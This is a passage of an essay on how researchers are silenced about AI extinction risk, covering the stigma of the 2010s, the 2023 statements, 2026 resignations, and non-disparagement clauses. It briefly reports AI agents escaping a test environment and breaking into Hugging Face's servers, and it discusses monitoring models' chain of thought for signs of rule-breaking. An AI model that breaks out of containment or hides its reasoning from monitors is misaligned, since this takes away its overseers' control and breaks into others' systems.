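That answer still leaves the risk, noted by Davis, that relatively privileged people who take up a neglected subject can crowd out the people whose interests are most at stake. Writers on AI could do this even with accurate definitions, if they discussed the silence of engineers at length and forgot whom the concept was for. But Catala also sees a risk in ignoring local biases, because they can hide wider ones. A committee that favours graduates of famous universities may keep out women, non-white people and poorer people without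 thinking about sex, race or class. An AI company that takes safety warnings seriously only from well-known researchers could do the same.

### Speakers who face both

Naomi, a Black researcher in her first year at an AI company, thinks the company's next model needs another month of testing because it might escape human control. Suppose her manager acts on a warning if he is at least 50% confident that it is sound, and would be 60% confident in this one if he had no prejudice. His contempt for talk of catastrophe lowers his confidence by 8 percentage points, and his low opinion of young Black women's judgement lowers it by another 8. He would therefore be 52% confident and act if the warning came from Ruth, who faces only the first prejudice, but he is 44% confident and does nothing when it comes from Naomi.

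Dembroff and Whitcomb describe cases like this, in which two prejudices together lead a hearer to reject a claim although neither would be enough by itself. Ruth could honestly tell Naomi that the manager listens to warnings. If Naomi said nothing the next time, Ruth might think her oversensitive.

One way to detect prejudice against a speaker is to have someone else say the same thing. Davis describes Lina, the only woman and only student of colour in a discussion group, who keeps suggesting that the others look at page forty-five. They ignore her or brush her off. Nearly ten minutes later a white male student recommends the same page, and everyone turns to it. Naomi might detect prejudice in the same way if Ruth repeated her warning, although the manager could have a fair reason to give more weight to someone with longer experience.

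Naomi's colleagues may well trust her on other subjects. Lowe points out that prejudice against speakers is usually selective, and that Tom Robinson's jurors never doubted that he could chop up a piece of furniture, but could not believe he had done it for nothing because he felt sorry for a white woman. Naomi's colleagues might likewise rely on her code but not on her forecasts. They might also expect her to study racial bias in AI and then call her too personally involved to be objective about it, a double bind that Davis describes among philosophers. If she instead said that extinction was very unlikely, they might assume she only wanted more money for research on bias. In real disputes, such as the one that preceded Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, it can be very hard to separate reactions to the speaker from reactions to what she says.

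Whether Naomi's silence is smothering on the strict reading depends on why she expects her hearers to misunderstand her. It could be smothering if they would misunderstand her warning because of what they assume about Black women. If she only withholds a test result that the sales team would misread whoever presented it, she is in the same position as Priya.

The two prejudices also call for different remedies. Davis observes that anonymous review can protect people from prejudice about their identity, but that nobody can make the content of a contribution anonymous. If Naomi sent her warning anonymously, her manager would be 52% confident in it, as he was when it came from Ruth, and he would act. But if each prejudice lowered his confidence by 15 points instead of 8, he would be only 45% confident in an anonymous warning and would ignore it, whether Naomi or Ruth had written it.

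## The stigma on AGI risk and its weakening in 2023

Naomi's manager discounted every warning about catastrophe, whoever gave it. People who worried about AGI in the 2010s say that most AI researchers did the same. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian MPs that human extinction was "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared that talking about it would hurt their careers. In 2023 hundreds of researchers signed a public statement about extinction, including some who had dismissed the idea for years. They may have found the courage to say what they already thought, or they may have changed their minds, in which case they hadn't been silencing themselves before.

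### The taboo

Krueger arrived in Montreal in 2013 as a master's student and wanted to know whether the experts had good reasons not to worry. In his memoir *Diary of a doomer*, he says he lay low at first because he wasn't sure how people would react. Then a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

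In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI might far surpass people and then wipe them out. One of Krueger's supervisors was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind today's AI systems). Krueger recalls that Bengio blamed the resulting worry on people reading too much science fiction. When Bengio sent the research group an article criticising an open letter on AI risk, Krueger replied that he agreed more with the "alarmists". The thread had 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger says that in those early years almost everyone he raised the subject with mocked him or called him crazy.

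Even people who only predicted AGI met this reaction. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told TIME in 2023 that he used to bring up AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". In 2011 he had publicly put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. He says that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both thought he was "pretty crazy". Anyone who wanted to warn about the dangers of AGI first had to persuade people that it was coming.

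Credentials didn't necessarily help. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the risk in 2013. According to the second part of *Diary of a doomer*, deep-learning researchers dismissed him as a specialist in old-fashioned methods.

Krueger and Legg both spoke up and did well, Krueger as a professor and Legg at the head of a leading laboratory. Neither names anyone who lost a job for talking about extinction, so their stories are better evidence of ridicule than of ruined careers. But students who avoided the subject in 2014 because of the ridicule are unlikely to have written memoirs about it. Krueger may also remember the period as slightly worse than it was. In an email from the time, which he reprints, he told his colleagues that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field".

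By 2016 most of the mockery had given way to politeness. When strangers at conferences asked Krueger what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would answer "that's cool" and describe their own research. He felt they were treating him like a cult member. This may be closer to testimonial quieting than the earlier rudeness was, because the strangers apparently didn't think he had anything to tell them. Bengio had at least argued with him, once pointing out that whales have bigger brains than people and aren't superintelligent. But the strangers may just have wanted to talk about their own work, as people at conferences often do.

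*Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) gives a historical explanation for the stigma. After several cycles of hype and disappointment in AI, by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. They dismissed outsiders who raised the question again as ignorant, though in Krueger's experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves. If he is right, their ignorance was predictable in Dotson's sense, because researchers had learned from their field that serious people worked on narrow tasks.

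Interviews from just before the change give this some support, but they also suggest that few researchers had been hiding a fear of extinction. Gates (2022), in *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, describes conversations with 86 researchers in February and March 2022. Only about 39% had heard of AI alignment, and most had never thought about what the world might look like in fifty years. Many complained about *Terminator* talk among the public. When Gates presented the arguments for catastrophe, some replied that AGI would need a different kind of system from deep learning, some that designers would not give an AI such badly chosen goals, and others that people could physically stop it. Gates disagreed with many of these replies, but researchers who gave them had understood at least part of the argument. Those who had never thought about the danger weren't keeping quiet about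 it, although a taboo may be one reason they hadn't thought about it.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the best-known joke of the period while he was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In a 2015 interview carried in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), he added that he didn't object to people starting committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it".

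Ng was joking, but he also had an argument. He thought that an evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that nobody knew how to do useful work on a problem that distant. He didn't rule it out. A hearer who accepts that a danger is possible and explains why he wouldn't work on it yet is not obviously incompetent, and a worried researcher could have replied by arguing about the date.

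But Ng was talking about AI that turns "evil", whereas Bostrom and Russell feared a system that pursued some other goal regardless of what happened to people in its way. Gates compares this to people stepping on ants without hating them. Ng may therefore have been rejecting a claim that few of the worried researchers had made. People also repeat a joke more readily than the reasons behind it. A student who had heard only the line about Mars would have concluded that the subject was silly, not that an eminent scientist thought it premature.

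Ng made the comparison when most researchers thought human-level AI was many decades away. He has been more careful since. In June 2023, he wrote in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, but felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind because he respected some of the people who were worried. He arranged to talk to several people who might explain it to him. That October, he still thought talk of an existential threat was vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

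### March to May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, who included Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to step in if they refused. They didn't use the word "extinction", but they asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might one day "replace us". Aguirre (2024) reports in *The Pause Letter* that the letter had 27,565 signatures by early May and more than 30,000 a year later.

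Around this time, a reporter at the White House asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI. Krueger writes that the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, couldn't suppress her laughter.

In early May, Hinton announced that he had left Google. He said the company had "acted very responsibly", though some people took his departure as a protest. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* quotes an interview in which he said, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." He also thought any praise he gave Google would be more credible once he no longer worked there.

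Hinton seems to have felt that an employee should weigh his employer's interests before speaking, and he left Google so that he would no longer have to. This differs from the reason Krueger gives for other researchers' silence. Hinton was 75 and one of the most honoured scientists in his field, so he had little to fear from ridicule, and he did not say that Google had threatened him. If he held anything back while he was there, it was probably out of a loyalty he accepted, and on Elford's account such silence is benign.

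On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger says he initiated the statement. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports more than 350 signatures, including those of Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed.

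The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* notes in its preamble that experts, journalists and the public were increasingly discussing AI's risks, but that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones. The organisers wanted to overcome this obstacle and create "common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who took these risks seriously.

According to the newsletter *AI #14*, someone asked the White House the question again that week, and this time "no one laughed". Critics of the statement mostly replied with arguments. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) called 2023 the year that extinction risk "went mainstream" and argued that the greatest risks came from the people who control AI. Some critics still made fun of it, including Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation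 behind the messaging app Signal, whom OODA Loop quotes as saying "Ghost stories are contagious."

### Pluralistic ignorance

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that even AI researchers commonly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many people expressed such concerns in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

Social scientists call the situation he describes pluralistic ignorance. Many people privately hold a view, and each wrongly thinks that few others do. In a lecture that nobody understands, for example, each student sees that no one else has asked a question, concludes that the others are following, and stays quiet, which misleads the rest. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced or unkind, so pluralistic ignorance can silence people whom no hearer has wronged.

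Hendrycks was promoting the statement and had an interest in saying that many people secretly agreed with it. Ng's June letter reports the opposite claim from the computer scientist Chris Manning, who thought a "large, quiet majority" in AI built useful software and didn't share the loud minority's fear of extinction. Hendrycks and Manning could both be right. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. A researcher with that estimate might sign a statement calling extinction risk a priority and still spend every working day thinking about other things.

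### Who goes first

Pluralistic ignorance can't explain all the silence, because people may know that others agree with them and still not want to be the first to say so. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this problem in 1978, with riots as his main example. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before she will.

Suppose ten researchers all think AI might cause a catastrophe, but each will say so only after a certain number of the others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one researcher at each. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first, the one with threshold 1 joins in, and those two are enough for the researcher with threshold 2. This continues until all ten have spoken.

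If a slightly stricter boss raises one researcher's threshold from 1 to 2, the researcher with threshold 0 still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak first. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of speakers falls from ten to one.

All ten people in the second group are worried, but an outsider would probably think that only the first group was full of worried people and that the second had one crank in it. The lone speaker may well also conclude that her colleagues aren't worried. So a threshold problem can produce pluralistic ignorance even where there was none at first.

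A joint statement can solve the second group's problem. Suppose an organiser writes to all ten researchers in private and promises to publish only if everyone signs. Each researcher then knows that her name will appear either beside nine others or not at all. Nobody's threshold is higher than nine, so they can all sign. Nobody has a reason to withdraw after publication, because she still has nine companions. So the same ten people, with the same thresholds, can settle into either near-silence or open agreement.

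Organisers can fail too. If the researcher with threshold 0 refuses to sign, perhaps because she dislikes petitions, the one with threshold 9 has only eight other possible signatories and drops out. That leaves too few for the one with threshold 8, and so on until nobody is left. Real thresholds are unlikely to be so finely balanced, and they probably depend on who has spoken as well as how many. A graduate student might need fifty ordinary signatures but only one from Hinton. According to Roose, the organisers of the May statement first showed it to a few eminent experts, including Hinton, and employees of the major laboratories signed after that. By the time junior employees saw the text, they could be fairly sure that signing it wouldn't make them look eccentric.

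The March letter was also a joint statement, but Roose notes that few people at the leading laboratories signed it. Having thirty thousand co-signers did not remove the main deterrent for them, which was their employer's displeasure. An OpenAI engineer who signed would have been publicly asking her company to stop its most important work. The May statement made no such request. Hendrycks told Roose that he had kept it short so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign, and that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. The short wording made the statement easier to sign, but it also made a signature less informative, since a person could sign whether she put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%.

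Publishing the names made the concern common knowledge, which an anonymous poll could not have done. Common knowledge is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. If Ruth reads in a poll that half of her colleagues are worried, she still can't tell whether they have read it or would be surprised if she raised the subject. After a front-page story about the heads of three AI companies, she knows that her manager has seen the story and that he knows she has. He can still disagree with her, but he can't easily pretend that only cranks talk about extinction.

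### Changed minds

Bengio's case doesn't fit this account, because he had not been waiting for others to speak. In April 2023, he explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* why he had signed the pause letter. He wrote that he probably wouldn't have signed it a year earlier, but that an "unexpected acceleration" in AI had changed his opinion.

Later that year he described the change in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on the subject and understood the argument, but he thought the danger was too distant to matter much. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning, although he suspected its makers had mostly just used more computing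 power and data. He had expected human-level AI in "decades to centuries", but now thought, with 90% confidence, that it would take 5 to 20 years.

If this is accurate, Bengio did not smother his views before 2023. He said what he thought, first that the worry was nonsense and later, by Krueger's account, that it was valid but not urgent. But in his essay he says that he had been "looking the other way" about catastrophe, and that researchers find it painful to think their life's work might be destructive. He had known the argument for about four years before he let it affect him, a delay that neither new evidence nor fear of colleagues fully explains.

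Legg's story is almost the reverse. He told TIME that he first made his forecast more than twenty years earlier and had never changed his mind. Over that time, people stopped calling him crazy. Unlike Legg, the industry leaders Hendrycks had in mind had, by Hendrycks's account, told only their friends that they were worried. The preamble to the May statement suggests that some signatories had been hiding their views, since it mentions the difficulty of speaking, and that others had only recently become worried, since it mentions a "growing number" of worried experts.

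Private records from before ChatGPT, such as emails, diaries and anonymous surveys, would help show how much of the shift came from researchers changing their minds and how much from their voicing views they already held. A researcher who signed the May 2023 statement on AI risk might have been saying privately since 2017 that AI could kill everyone, in which case signing made her existing view public. If her old emails instead show her agreeing with Andrew Ng that worrying about evil AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, she changed her mind. Asking signatories now is less reliable, because those who have come to fear AI may remember always having had doubts, and those who kept quiet for years may prefer to say that the evidence was not yet in.

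Timing would also help separate the two explanations. If new systems changed people's minds, worry should have spread after each big release, even among researchers who hadn't heard of any letter. If people had been waiting for others to speak up, voiced worry should have jumped after the statements, even when no new system had appeared. The two White House briefings are a small test of this. GPT-4 was already out when the press secretary laughed during the first, and nobody had released a clearly better model by the second. In between, Hinton had left Google and the heads of the leading laboratories had signed the statement. So journalists and officials were probably responding to who was raising the concern. One could also test this by telling a random half of a group of researchers how many of their colleagues were privately worried, then inviting everyone to sign a statement. If the informed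 half signed more often, beliefs about colleagues had been holding people back.

The two explanations can also both be true. In the group where only one researcher spoke, suppose that GPT-4 alarms just one of the others, and her threshold falls from 2 to 1. She speaks, and the rest follow in turn until all ten have spoken. GPT-4 has changed only one person's view, but without it, only the first researcher would have spoken.

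### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

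Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but added, "I hear the same people express fear privately" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hendrycks had said much the same in 2023. If Coxon is right, the May statement did not end the gap between what people say in private and in public, and they now hide how frightened they are. However, he named nobody, and people may sound calmer in interviews simply because they have had time to think.

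Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied with an estimate of more than 10% within a decade, going further than Coxon's post, which had given no number. The Next Web stresses that this was a personal estimate and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon. All three publicly backed, under their own names and while employed by an AI company, the kind of claim that had once made Krueger's labmates look at him as if he were crazy.

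Other employees had already spoken out in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Nolan puts the number above 1,300. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, so junior employees who signed did so alongside very senior people.

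Lichtenberg asks why Coxon's post reached more than 100 million views within days, when earlier resignation posts with much the same message had not. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. One of his answers is that the public had turned against data centres, largely over electricity bills. Another is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones.

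The public attention to AI risk in 2026 calls for as much caution as the silence of 2014, because both are weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Hardly anyone in Montreal admitted to worrying about extinction, but some people may have been hiding their worry and most had never thought about it. When a hundred million people look at a warning, many of them are following one another. Someone who believes Coxon because she resents her electricity bill has judged the evidence no better than someone who laughed at Krueger.

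The stigma has not entirely gone. "Doomer" is still a term of ridicule, though Krueger now applies it to himself in the title of his memoir. The word lets people dismiss someone without saying which step of her argument they reject. Fortune (2026) opened a piece on Coxon with "Another day, another doomsday AI post", which sounds more tired than mocking.

Much of the suspicion facing AI company employees has moved from their competence to their sincerity. In the mid-2010s Bengio attributed fears about AI risk to too much science fiction, whereas in 2026 many told Hubinger that he was advertising. Krueger describes the same shift, from objections that real AI is too far off to objections that it is all hype, and replies that people were working on AI safety before any of today's leading AI companies existed. Insiders find this suspicion hard to answer because the job that gives them knowledge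 also gives them a financial motive. Coxon could answer it better than most, including Hubinger, who stayed. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Despite the shift in suspicion, contracts and the threat of dismissal can still deter employees from criticising their own company.

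Inside some companies the pressure may have reversed. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true of Anthropic, a junior engineer there who thinks the danger is tiny disagrees with most of the people who judge her work, though none of them would necessarily hold it against her. By contrast, when Krueger was a student in Montreal, he feared extinction and his eminent supervisor dismissed the idea.

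## Fear of punishment inside AI companies

An AI company may control a large part of an employee's savings, as well as her salary, references and access to the work she cares about. Krueger's labmates in Montreal could make him feel foolish, but they had no control over his savings. In 2024 and again in 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained publicly that this kind of control by AI companies was keeping people quiet.

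### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies often pay employees partly in equity, a share in the company's value that "vests", or becomes theirs, in stages. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose equity that had already vested. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, she describes an exit agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbade former employees to criticise the company. They couldn't even reveal that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

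A comment on the forum post *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* uses press reports to explain how this worked. The employment contract required departing employees to sign a "general release" or give up their vested units. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past disputes, so new employees had little reason to worry about it. But the release that OpenAI gave them when they left also contained the lifetime ban on criticism. The commenter thought the ban was unenforceable, because contract law doesn't generally allow one side to impose new terms without giving something in return.

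Even if the commenter was right, the ban could have deterred people. Suppose a departing employee has $2 million in vested equity, and her lawyer thinks there is only a 5% chance that the company could take it. Refusing to sign would cost her $100,000 on average, plus the expense of a long lawsuit, while signing would cost her no money.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher with nearly $2 million at stake, refused to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, reports that OpenAI dropped the clauses from future contracts and released former employees from theirs, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements and promised not to enforce old ones against employees who raised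 safety concerns.

The secrecy was arguably worse than the ban, because people can discount former employees' silence only if they know that those employees may not criticise the company. Otherwise, they will naturally suppose that the former employees have nothing bad to report.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

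Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, but only two of the seven former ones did. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed by name. Thirteen people are too few to prove much, but one would expect this pattern if current employees had the most to lose.

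At least four of the seven named signatories have done well since. AIWI reports that Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler work at Anthropic, and Jacob Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center. So signing evidently didn't shut people out of the whole field, though those with excellent prospects may have been the most willing to give their names.

### Three dismissals

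In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the end of September OpenAI dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

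OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

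Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he objected. Wang wrote that the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied to these charges, and to rumours circulating in the company, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They explained that Wang had needed access to the executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it afterwards, but the department did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. He checked with his managers and took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them. All three denied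 leaking anything to the press.

OpenAI says the rules were clear, while the researchers say the company was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the rules and the messages. Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI may have had real grounds to distrust people who told outsiders more than it wanted, and the researchers may have thought in good faith that they were doing their jobs.

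Either way, the dismissals could frighten the people who remain. An employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs, but not exactly what they did wrong, can't tell which of her own habits could get her fired. She may stop talking to outside auditors, though no rule forbids it. OpenAI could reassure her by explaining what the three did, but employers often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public.

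Wang's warning may add to the fear. She wrote that the message to those still at OpenAI was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Her colleagues need to know this if she is right, but if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, she is like the campaigners who told students that professors marked them down for their politics.

Individual cases of possible retaliation are hard to judge. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove retaliation in the case of an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company's stated reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

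Figures for a whole company would be more informative. Suppose a company dismisses 3% of its staff each year for ordinary reasons, and 200 employees raise safety concerns. About six of them would lose their jobs within a year even without retaliation, and colleagues might think each had been dismissed for speaking up. If twelve lost their jobs, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Outsiders don't have these figures, but a company that wanted to show it doesn't retaliate could give them to an independent auditor.

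### Google DeepMind's clause

In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Google DeepMind staff were protesting against a non-disparagement clause that still binds them after they leave. According to The A.V. Club's summary of the report, *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, staff had begun petitioning their bosses to remove the clause. Dozens had joined an internal discussion of it, the article adds, and some compared it to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

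Google told the Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, and that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". It had stopped including the clause in new contracts but hadn't changed the old ones. An anonymous employee replied that if the clause wasn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". That is possible, though companies also keep old contract terms out of habit.

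Promising not to enforce a clause protects people less than removing it, because Google's managers could change their minds, although a court might hold them to their word. The promise also doesn't help current employees who want to criticise the company.

Still, it matters to people like Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October and then spoke out despite the clause. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she says she had always been ready to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different". Someone sued by a company worth about $3.5 trillion can't tell in advance how much she might lose, whereas a dismissed employee loses one salary and can look for another.

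Liguori objected to Google's work for the Israeli government, not to the risk of catastrophe, but a ban on criticising Google covers both subjects. It also applies to a sceptic who leaves and wants to tell the public that Google exaggerates what its models can do.

### References, colleagues and the next job

A company can also discourage employees from speaking without threatening anyone. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a researcher who falls out with one has few others to work for, and will probably need a reference from the first. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that some DeepMind employees may not work elsewhere in the industry for up to a year after leaving. Google defends this as standard practice, but a year away could leave a researcher badly out of date in a field that changes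 every month.

Access to colleagues and models may matter even more to people who took the job to make AI safer. When the guard took Korbak's badge, Korbak also lost his place in the work on monitoring. An employee who fears this may keep quiet even if she has plenty of money, because speaking up could end her chance to do anything about the danger.

### Legitimate secrets

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as customers' private conversations, methods for getting a model to help build a weapon, and new training techniques that competitors would copy. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepts that companies may protect trade secrets, and that employees should first raise concerns through an adequate internal process where one exists.

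An employee who agrees that such a rule is fair is like Jeannette, the creationist who teaches evolution. She is keeping a promise she endorses, and nobody has wronged her.

Non-disparagement clauses are harder to defend on these grounds. If Ruth left her company and said she thought it was reckless, she would break the clause without revealing any trade secrets.

Even fair confidentiality rules can weaken a warning. Ruth may be free to say "10%" but not to describe the tests that persuaded her. Her listeners then have to take her word for it, and they may reasonably give it little weight. An outside auditor who can see the tests under the same duty of secrecy partly solves this problem, which is one reason the rules for talking to METR matter.

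### Punishment without misunderstanding

A manager who punishes an employee for warning that a model is dangerous usually understands the warning and would prefer that customers, investors or regulators didn't hear it. Dotson's second circumstance, an incompetent audience, is therefore missing, so an employee who keeps quiet for fear of punishment has not smothered her testimony. If the punishment is severe enough, her silence is non-voluntary in Elford's sense.

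A company has little reason to ban someone from criticizing it for life, and to threaten millions of dollars of their equity, unless it expects the public to understand what they would say.

Dotson regards smothering as coerced too, but she allows for other kinds of coerced silence. These can be at least as serious. An employee who would lose $2 million for speaking may have a stronger complaint than one who stays quiet at lunch because they expect to be misunderstood.

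The distinction also affects what would help an employee speak up. Explaining herself more clearly won't help if her manager already understands her, and it may make things worse. If she is keeping quiet because her audience would misread her, cancelling her contract terms won't solve the problem.

Some managers punish employees because they misunderstood what the employees said. Suppose Ruth reports a weakness in a safety test, and her manager takes this as an accusation that he cheated. He moves her to another team. Whether her later silence could be testimonial smothering depends on what he would have done if he had understood her. If he would have thanked her, his misunderstanding explains the punishment, and her silence may be smothering. If he would have moved her anyway because the report delayed a launch, her silence is the result of ordinary coercion.

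### What outsiders would make of it

Smothering is more likely when employees consider speaking to people outside the company. Many recent AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is about to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An outsider could easily mistake this technical worry about a safety tool for news that AI models are already plotting.

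Suppose Hana works on monitoring and tests a program that detects when an AI model breaks rules. In 100 cases of rule-breaking, the program catches 95 if it can read the model's reasoning, but only 70 if it can't. The next model will write out much less of its reasoning. Hana would like to tell a journalist, but when a colleague described a similar result, the newspaper reported that AI had learned to hide its thoughts. Readers concluded that the model was evil, and their company was embarrassed and stopped publishing the tests. Hana smothers her testimony if she keeps quiet because she has good reason to expect the same mistake, and that mistake comes from predictable ignorance.

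A real episode partly resembles this. Korbak and colleagues denied leaking information about supposed new, harder-to-monitor models to a news site, and added that the resulting article had undermined their own work on limits to such models. They don't explain how, and readers may have understood the article perfectly well. But insiders who want more caution can evidently have their own reasons to fear publicity.

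Hana's contract probably also forbids her to publish the result, so she may have two reasons for silence, either of which would be enough. One could separate them by asking whether she would tell a journalist if her company gave permission, and whether she would tell a specialist such as METR if it didn't. If she would tell both with permission but neither without it, the contract keeps her quiet. If she wouldn't tell the journalist even with permission, she is worried about being misread.

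Google's promise could be a similar rough test. If many former DeepMind employees start criticising the company now that it has promised not to sue, fear of a lawsuit was probably holding them back. If few do, the others may fear something else or have no complaints.

The two kinds of silence can also reinforce each other. Even a fair confidentiality rule can help create the conditions for smothering later, because a company that keeps its safety tests secret leaves the public with no way to learn how such tests work or what a bad result looks like. The public's ignorance is then predictable in Dotson's sense, and an employee who finally gets permission to speak may find that nobody can understand her.

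### Whistleblower law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that somebody has broken a law. This leaves a large gap for AI, because a company can build something very dangerous without doing anything illegal. The main laws and proposals deal with that gap differently:

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Whom it protects | Does it cover lawful but dangerous conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
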